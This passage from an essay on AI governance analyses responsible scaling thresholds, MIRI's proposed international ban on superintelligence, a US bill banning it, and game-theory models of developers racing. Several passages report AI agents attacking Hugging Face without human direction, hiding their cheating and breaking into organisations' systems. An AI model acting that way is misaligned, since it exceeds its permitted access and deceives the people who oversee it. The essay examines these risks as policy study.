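A threshold can be useful without being exactly right. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that many threats call for the same precautions, so a company that secures its weights against one danger is better prepared for others. Developers can also correct a threshold as they learn. In 2026 Karnofsky asked critics to judge each revision on its merits, because a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that don't make anyone safer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found this position hard to reconcile with his earlier if-then paper. But Karnofsky had already allowed for escape clauses in that paper, and had warned that many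 of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might soon look ill-conceived.

A bad threshold should change, but a developer learns that a threshold is badly drawn at about the same time as it learns that the threshold is expensive, and outsiders can't easily tell which led to the revision. A threshold fixed in advance is valuable mostly because the company chose it before it had a finished model to sell. Requiring an outsider's consent to loosen it would preserve much of that value while still letting the company correct mistakes.

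#### Having safeguards ready in time

The best evidence for this assumption is also from Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that without something like its policy, the company's models would have been much easier to trick into giving weapons advice. The work involved several departments with other priorities, and a public standard gave them a common goal. He isn't certain that the work was worth the effort, but he thinks it showed that such a policy can get a company to do things it otherwise wouldn't.

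The next level of security would probably have required protecting weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. The goal seemed too distant to plan for, so the urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared.

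Safeguards can also fail in practice, as when Anthropic left the contractor chats unfiltered. Bengio and colleagues found that attempts to get around models' safeguards succeeded less often than before, but still fairly often.

A supporter can answer that the pause is meant for late safeguards. If they aren't ready, the developer waits, and nobody is in danger from the unfinished model. This is logically correct, so a conditional pause can still protect people when this assumption is false. But the developer then has to be willing to keep its promise for years, not weeks. Karnofsky now writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies he helped to design, and that he does not want responsible companies to slow down alone when others won't. On that view, the promise gives engineers a deadline but will not hold the company back if they miss it by a wide margin.

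#### Calling the trigger honestly

A developer that announces it has reached a threshold must do expensive work and may have to halt, so it has a reason to find that it hasn't reached it. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, one of its justifications, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky also felt that the approach of the next level was putting distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

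Developers have nevertheless treated triggers as met against their own interest, as several did in 2025 and OpenAI did with Astra. This counts in their favour, but they gave up fairly little, since the companies in 2025 still released their models and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. It is much harder to predict what a company would do if honestly acknowledging that a trigger had been met meant stopping for years.

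One solution is to let a company admit to a danger without having to halt development. Williams and Freund reluctantly favour this. They think it is better for a developer to be open about what it will do than to maintain a promise it won't honour, and they value regular public reports on risk. A company can admit to a danger more easily if it doesn't have to halt, but the admission also protects people less. Williams and Freund expect that a report describing unacceptable risks would cause less alarm than a pause, and they note that the company would still be assessing its own risks.

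The other solution is to give the decision to somebody else, as the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing would. An auditor has no product to delay, although one that developers choose and pay may hesitate to stop them. Few organisations could do the job, and in 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only METR. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic gave the lack of established reviewers as a reason for not accepting broader outside review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

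## Research institutes that call for a ban on superintelligence

A conditional pause protects people only if somebody notices a dangerous ability in time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop such abilities, so the limit has to apply well before a system becomes dangerous. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. The Future of Life Institute has also moved towards a prohibition, by a different route.

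### How MIRI came to want a halt

MIRI originally aimed to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" was the point at which machines more intelligent than people would start designing still better ones, and the institute meant to bring it closer by writing a program that could improve its own design. Yudkowsky at first assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also work out what was right. Within a few years he gave up that assumption, and the institute began working on how to make such a machine friendly to people.

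In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky favoured outpacing other developers' harmful AI over blocking it. He classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. One capable group can speed up a good technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting it takes practically everyone, which he considered impossible. He put more hope in a small team building a safe superintelligence first.

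MIRI took its present name in 2013 and worked mainly on the mathematics of safe AI, but this research had largely failed by the end of 2020. On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

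MIRI therefore now recommends a halt, which its founder once thought impossible. Two developments make this less inconsistent than it looks. The plan to build a safe system first had gone badly, so a halt only had to be more likely to succeed than the alternative. AI development had also come to depend on thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, which governments can count. But the 2008 objection still applies to any state that refuses to join, and much of MIRI's proposal is meant to address it.

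### The proposed international agreement

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, presented the agreement at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues start from the view that no government should accept a risk that high, whatever the benefits. They add that other industries routinely guard against risks hundreds of times less likely.

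The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing Executive Council. The coalition would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. The coalition would not restrict smaller runs.

The upper limit would forbid training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models like these. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

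The coalition would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside those facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

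Under the 16-chip rule, a small hidden cluster could still carry out a run that should have had approval, but would struggle to carry out a forbidden one. As a rough estimate, if each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

That protection would not last if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and the small cluster could then take a week to train a model that matches today's 10²⁴-operation model. A single discovery can also reduce the number sharply. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of 7.2.

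The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think this restriction could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars would continue.

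The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, then use diplomacy and economic sanctions. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. This wording is much milder than Yudkowsky's in 2023, but it doesn't exclude force. Without some such threat, the agreement would restrain only the states willing to join, which need restraining least.

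The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues don't set exact terms for lifting it, but they suggest several conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. Development would then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring.

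The proposal may already be out of date in one respect. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before any system could automate AI research, because such a system is dangerous to run as well as to train. They warned that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than those in their draft. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an investigation by colleagues at METR that AI had already passed Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerating the company's progress. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. If Cotra is right, governments that signed the agreement today would also have to restrict how developers use finished models.

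### The Future of Life Institute's three texts

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pledge against autonomous weapons, took eight years to reach a similar position. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers and executives together at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They drew up 23 principles, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles* reproduces. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", is that teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The twenty-second is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict control. None of the principles is a call to stop development, and the last even allows for somebody developing superintelligence, as long as it serves all of humanity.

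The second text was an open letter of 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that developers and independent experts could write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the first signatories included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not pause.

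In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, which Scher and colleagues quote. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control.

| | Principles, 2017 | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is directed at | Cutting corners on safety | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
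| How long | No stop | At least six months | No fixed end |
| What should happen before work resumes | Nothing, as work continues | Time passes, ideally with shared safety rules in place | Scientific consensus and public support |

The 2025 statement called for a longer halt than the 2023 proposal but demanded less of developers in the short run. Under the 2023 proposal, a laboratory would have had to cancel its next model. Under the 2025 statement, it could release many more models, as long as none was superintelligent and it wasn't working towards superintelligence. That probably made the statement easier to sign, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It also lets a developer postpone the argument over halting by denying that its current work leads to superintelligence.

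No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Anthropic and Google released stronger models before the end of the year. The letter did make the subject respectable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit them to any action.

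By early 2026, several of the same people said they would like to slow down. Sanders' office quotes Musk as saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, and Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. Their condition was already in the letter, which had asked for a pause that included all the key developers. Nobody had provided a way to make the others stop, and the 2025 statement doesn't provide one either.

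### What critics say about a ban

The best-known early criticism of the pause letter came from people who also distrust AI companies. On 31 March 2023, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google, published a reply by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and passed over harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, producing floods of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that made companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

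The criticism is a little unfair to the letter, which did ask whether machines should fill information channels with falsehoods and take away people's jobs. But the halt it proposed, on larger models, would not have helped anyone harmed by an existing model. The weakest part of the reply now is that it treats uncontrolled AI as a fantasy, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction three years later. Even so, the UN panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which supports the view of Gebru and the other critics that attention should go to what companies do. Governments could regulate that conduct and also ban superintelligence, since the two compete mainly for politicians' attention.

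Other critics think a ban would block too much progress in AI. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) describes Yudkowsky and Soares' book as an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) argues that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all, and favors enforcing existing laws when a system hacks a network or commits fraud.

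Existing laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, so they offer little protection against a danger that might kill everyone. The objection about lost benefits is stronger. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo some useful abilities. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could still produce some of the medical benefits. But a general model that could do original research in many fields would probably need more training than the agreement allows, and people who might have benefited from its discoveries would have to wait. Whether that wait is justified depends on how likely catastrophe is without a halt.

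The agreement would also give governments new power by centralising chips and tracking researchers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse this power. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards.

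This reply answers critics who fear corporate power, but it compares the agreement with only one alternative. Licensing or slower development might avoid both dangers, though Scher and colleagues doubt that any regulator would know which systems to approve. The reply also fits poorly with their main argument. They expect that nobody, including its owners, could control a superintelligence built soon, so it could lead to a corporate dictatorship only if they are wrong. The agreement would also give China's government, which already restricts its citizens' speech and movements, a leading role and another reason to watch scientists.

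A third worry is that the ban might never end. "Broad scientific consensus" has no agreed measure, and people could cite a few prominent dissenters to deny that it exists. Scher and colleagues' requirement for a record of solved problems is more concrete, but they also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people could not recover from a mistake. During a halt, researchers could build their record only on weaker systems. Sceptics could then always say that the record didn't cover the hardest cases, and MIRI's own reasoning would lend that objection some support.

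The conflict doesn't make the condition impossible to meet. Engineers sometimes understand a system well enough to predict how a larger one will behave, and a mature theory of alignment might make this possible for AI. Scher and colleagues also accept that a shorter halt of perhaps five years might substantially reduce the risk, and they leave it to world leaders to weigh the benefits of different lengths. That flexibility makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also means that leaders could end the halt before anyone had solved the problem.

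### A bill that has to define superintelligence

A criminal law banning superintelligence has to define exactly what it covers, unlike an institute's call for a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

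The pause has a measurable trigger and a condition for ending it that a government could meet. A government that disliked the policy could end the pause quickly with weak rules, though, and one that liked it could prolong the pause by delaying hiring. The threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's, so a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would break MIRI's international agreement but fall outside the American pause.

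The permanent ban has no release condition, so unless Congress repealed it, it would remain in force even after the scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute's statement asks for. Its scope is also harder to determine, because it depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed within three weeks. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued when the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The definition also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity.

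The revision removed systems that only equal people, but left unclear whether "human performance" means that of an average adult, a professional or the best person alive. Today's leading models would be much closer to the threshold under the first reading than the last. The result also depends on how the domains are chosen and counted. Machines do well if arithmetic, translation and chess are three domains and running a household is one, but a different list could reverse the result. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that beat people at 60% of tasks could therefore be illegal under the bill without being superintelligent by MIRI's definition.

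Under the second test, prosecutors would have to rely on predictions that experts dispute, because nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system could overthrow humanity.

#### The precursor traits

The sponsors tried to solve this by also banning warning signs. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

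The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including for internal use. It therefore covers private use, which many companies' promises leave out because they apply only to release. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. In it, the sponsors said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the banned list. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

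The charge seems correct for the leading models, given the bill's wording. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers and tried to hide their cheating, so they had at least two of the traits. The word "possess" could also cover a university that had downloaded a capable model to study it. Some of this breadth was deliberate. The sponsors said they wanted an immediate halt to dangerous abilities, including the development of AI by AI, and the new department would supervise the removal of those abilities from existing systems. People who think current models are too dangerous will see this as a reason to support the bill. The fairer complaint is that the bill's title describes a ban on a future technology, while its text covers products that companies sell now.

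The list would also cover systems that few people fear. A model that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and a program that rewrites part of its own code modifies its functions. Prosecutors might ignore such cases, but relying on them to do so would give them a great deal of discretion. A narrower list, with a stated level of ability for each trait and a standard test to measure it, would avoid some of this, but it would bring back the problems with testing that made MIRI prefer a limit on computing power.

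Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Some people who favour regulation think the bill goes too far. According to RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus called a permanent ban by one country "too broad" but described parts of the bill as defensible.

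In November Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, would presumably welcome that, as he has called the practice "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The shorter bill would still need to define the term, which the larger bill uses once without a definition. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies apply it to any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says the term often refers to full automation.

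A ban on the broad version would prohibit engineers from using AI to write code for the next model, which they have done for years. A company could get around a ban on the narrow version by having one employee approve each step, even if they understood very little of the work.

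## Whether to halt when rivals will not

No government has banned superintelligence, so a developer that thinks its next system is too dangerous must decide what to do while its rivals carry on. Anthropic has argued publicly that a developer in this position should not promise to stop.

### The argument from rivals

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If one developer stops, others will build the system anyway.
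2. The others will build it less safely.
3. The developer that stops will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.
4. So stopping alone makes the world less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) makes most of this argument in its introduction. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. The passage dates from February, when Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe. To show that a pause would do so, a developer has to establish all three premises for its own case.

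In November Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He was writing about AI development as a whole, and the first two reasons are much weaker against a halt by one company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with China, and most of the benefits would still arrive if rivals would build the same system anyway. His third reason, that developers can build AI safely, is in doubt when a company is considering a halt.

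### How long a lead lasts

The effect of halting alone depends partly on how soon rivals would build the same system. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and its rivals don't slow down. If it pauses for four months, nobody has the dangerous system during that time, and it resumes with a two-month lead. If it needs two years to make the system safe, rivals catch up after six months, and the other eighteen months of its pause don't protect anyone from what they build.

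In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk. Neither promise covers a close race against even one careless rival. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

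Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how far ahead the leading ones are. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies were not terribly far behind the frontier. In September, Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up.

Some evidence suggests that a lead can survive an interruption. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer to comply with US export controls. In September, Karpf (2026) still described Anthropic as winning the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This suggests that an interruption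 of a few weeks would not end a developer's lead, but it tells us little about a pause of a year, because suspending access to a model is much easier than halting training.

A leading developer also speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If the leader stopped releasing models, rivals that depend on distillation would still develop harmful AI, but later. Nobody has measured how much later, and the largest developers do plenty of research of their own.

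Karpf argues that none of this is inevitable, because money drives the race and regulation can change what is profitable. That is a good reason for a government to act, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide whether to halt before the government acts.

### Which developer is the careful one

Developers have some reason to distrust each other's safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and Meta reported similar behaviour. Developers also know little about each other's safeguards. In a 30 November post, OpenAI said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

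Every developer can argue that if it halts, less careful rivals will carry on. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, yet all five continue. One may be right, but its own confidence is poor evidence of that, because the other four are just as confident. To find out, it would need a comparison by someone with access to all five.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post added that a company's caution depends on what it does, so a careful developer that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless one becomes careless too. The argument from rivals therefore supports continuing only while the developer's safeguards remain clearly better than those its rivals would use.

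### What a lone pause would cost

A developer that stops training new models can still study its existing ones. Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. If so, a company could pause and do useful safety research for some time. Money would be a bigger problem, because customers would move to better models and investors might follow them. Staff might leave too, and findings about an old model might not apply to a rival's new one.

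Influence might also decline more slowly than the argument suggests. Amodei thinks Anthropic starts a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger models, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed with broadly similar frameworks. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's looser policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

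A company that paused and gave up billions of dollars because it thought its product was dangerous would be hard to accuse of hype, and governments might listen. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen in some circumstances. In the politics of February 2026, though, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and hire. He also thinks that companies are more likely to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't expect to win the race, so a leader that is still racing is in the best position to propose one.

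He has a private document on when it would be right for a developer to pause alone. Rivals and governments can't rely on conditions they haven't seen, so the document can't serve as a promise.

Anthropic's experience partly supports his pessimism. The ambiguous evidence from its weapons tests did little to persuade governments, and US policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. But Anthropic added safeguards and kept releasing models, so its experience doesn't show whether a costly pause would be more persuasive.

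Later events are more encouraging. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September, and within days the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, so it is hard to say how much either sacrifice contributed. Karnofsky made his prediction before these events, and no leading developer has yet tested it with a long pause.

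### George the chemist

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person is excused for doing something if somebody else would do it anyway. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the work more zealously.

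A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would apparently have to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objected that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that this reasoning requires George to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a sum.

Even if only results matter, the colleague's advice depends heavily on George being bad at the job. If he turned out to be a brilliant weapons chemist, he would make things worse by taking the post. The argument from rivals has the same weakness when the leading developer uses it. George's replacement could also start at once, whereas the rival that would take the leading developer's place may be months behind.

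The comparison also favours the developer in one respect, because George can't make a nerve agent safe, but a developer can build a safer AI system than its rival would and publish its methods for others to copy. The excuse is stronger for a company whose safeguards actually spread than for one that mainly spreads capabilities.

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, discusses the same excuse. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred villagers. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small to notice. A developer that adds a small risk to an already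 large one is in a similar position.

That does not answer the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. If a bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. Glover took this excuse more seriously, but warned that people overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. Those effects should be unusually large in frontier AI, because there are few developers and they watch each other closely.

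### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when a promise could stop a race. Two developers each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0, and the other's payoff depends on whether winning is worth the danger.

| One developer's choice | Payoff if the other pauses | Payoff if the other races |
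|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when shared danger cuts that to 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, racing is always the better choice for each developer. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise with no penalty for breaking it is useless here, since each developer gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its promise. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make pausing better whatever the other developer does.

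Playing repeatedly can also give developers a reason to keep the promise. If each will race forever once the other has cheated, then with these payoffs keeping the promise is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least one in three. This reason may disappear if the winner of a round gains a permanent advantage, because there may not be another round.

Now suppose the lone racer's system might also destroy its own developer, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Each developer then does best by doing what the other does. Let *q* be the probability that the other will pause. Pausing is worth 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is better when *q* is more than one half.

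In this version, a promise can work without a penalty if it convinces each developer that the other is more likely than not to pause. It should therefore be public, specific and possible to check. Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so suits this case. The developers would also need to agree on a date to stop, so that neither waits for the other.

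In both versions, a developer that pauses alone does worst, which helps explain why companies avoid promising to do so. But the payoffs measure only how the developers fare. A company could lose its business by pausing and still leave the world safer, so the game doesn't prove the argument from rivals.

Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma does not describe today's industry, because some companies near the frontier would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". That could be worse than a prisoner's dilemma. A company in fourth place might prefer a race to a pause by everyone, since the pause would keep it there. Promises from its rivals would not persuade such a company to pause, so someone would have to compel it.

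### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can also cut corners on safety without abandoning it altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

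A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level. The answer depends on what the teams know:

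- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Safety can't exceed 1, so a team takes full precautions whenever its formula gives 1 or more. When everything is public, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the runner-up gains nothing by taking fewer precautions to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 20% chance of disaster if it is ahead by 0.8, and a 90% chance if it is ahead by only 0.1.

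These are the overall chances of disaster when one puts some sample values into the formulas:

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

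Less enmity between teams and a greater reward for skill always reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless winner less likely.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing. They then choose their level of safety for an average race, whereas a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes a much larger risk. However, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the second row, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

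OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well its language models predict text, partly to help the industry agree on thresholds. In the race model, publishing such figures could make a close race more dangerous. But in the two-developer game, evidence that a rival is keeping its promise can stop the race. A confidential inspector could provide some of that evidence by telling rivals about a developer's safeguards without revealing its capabilities.

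Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a simplification. It assumes that there is only one winner, that teams can't stop or make agreements, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. Developers today also can't be as ignorant as the teams in the model's safest case, because they can try each other's products. The model is most useful for showing that a developer's safety can depend on the size of its lead even when its intentions don't change.

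### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

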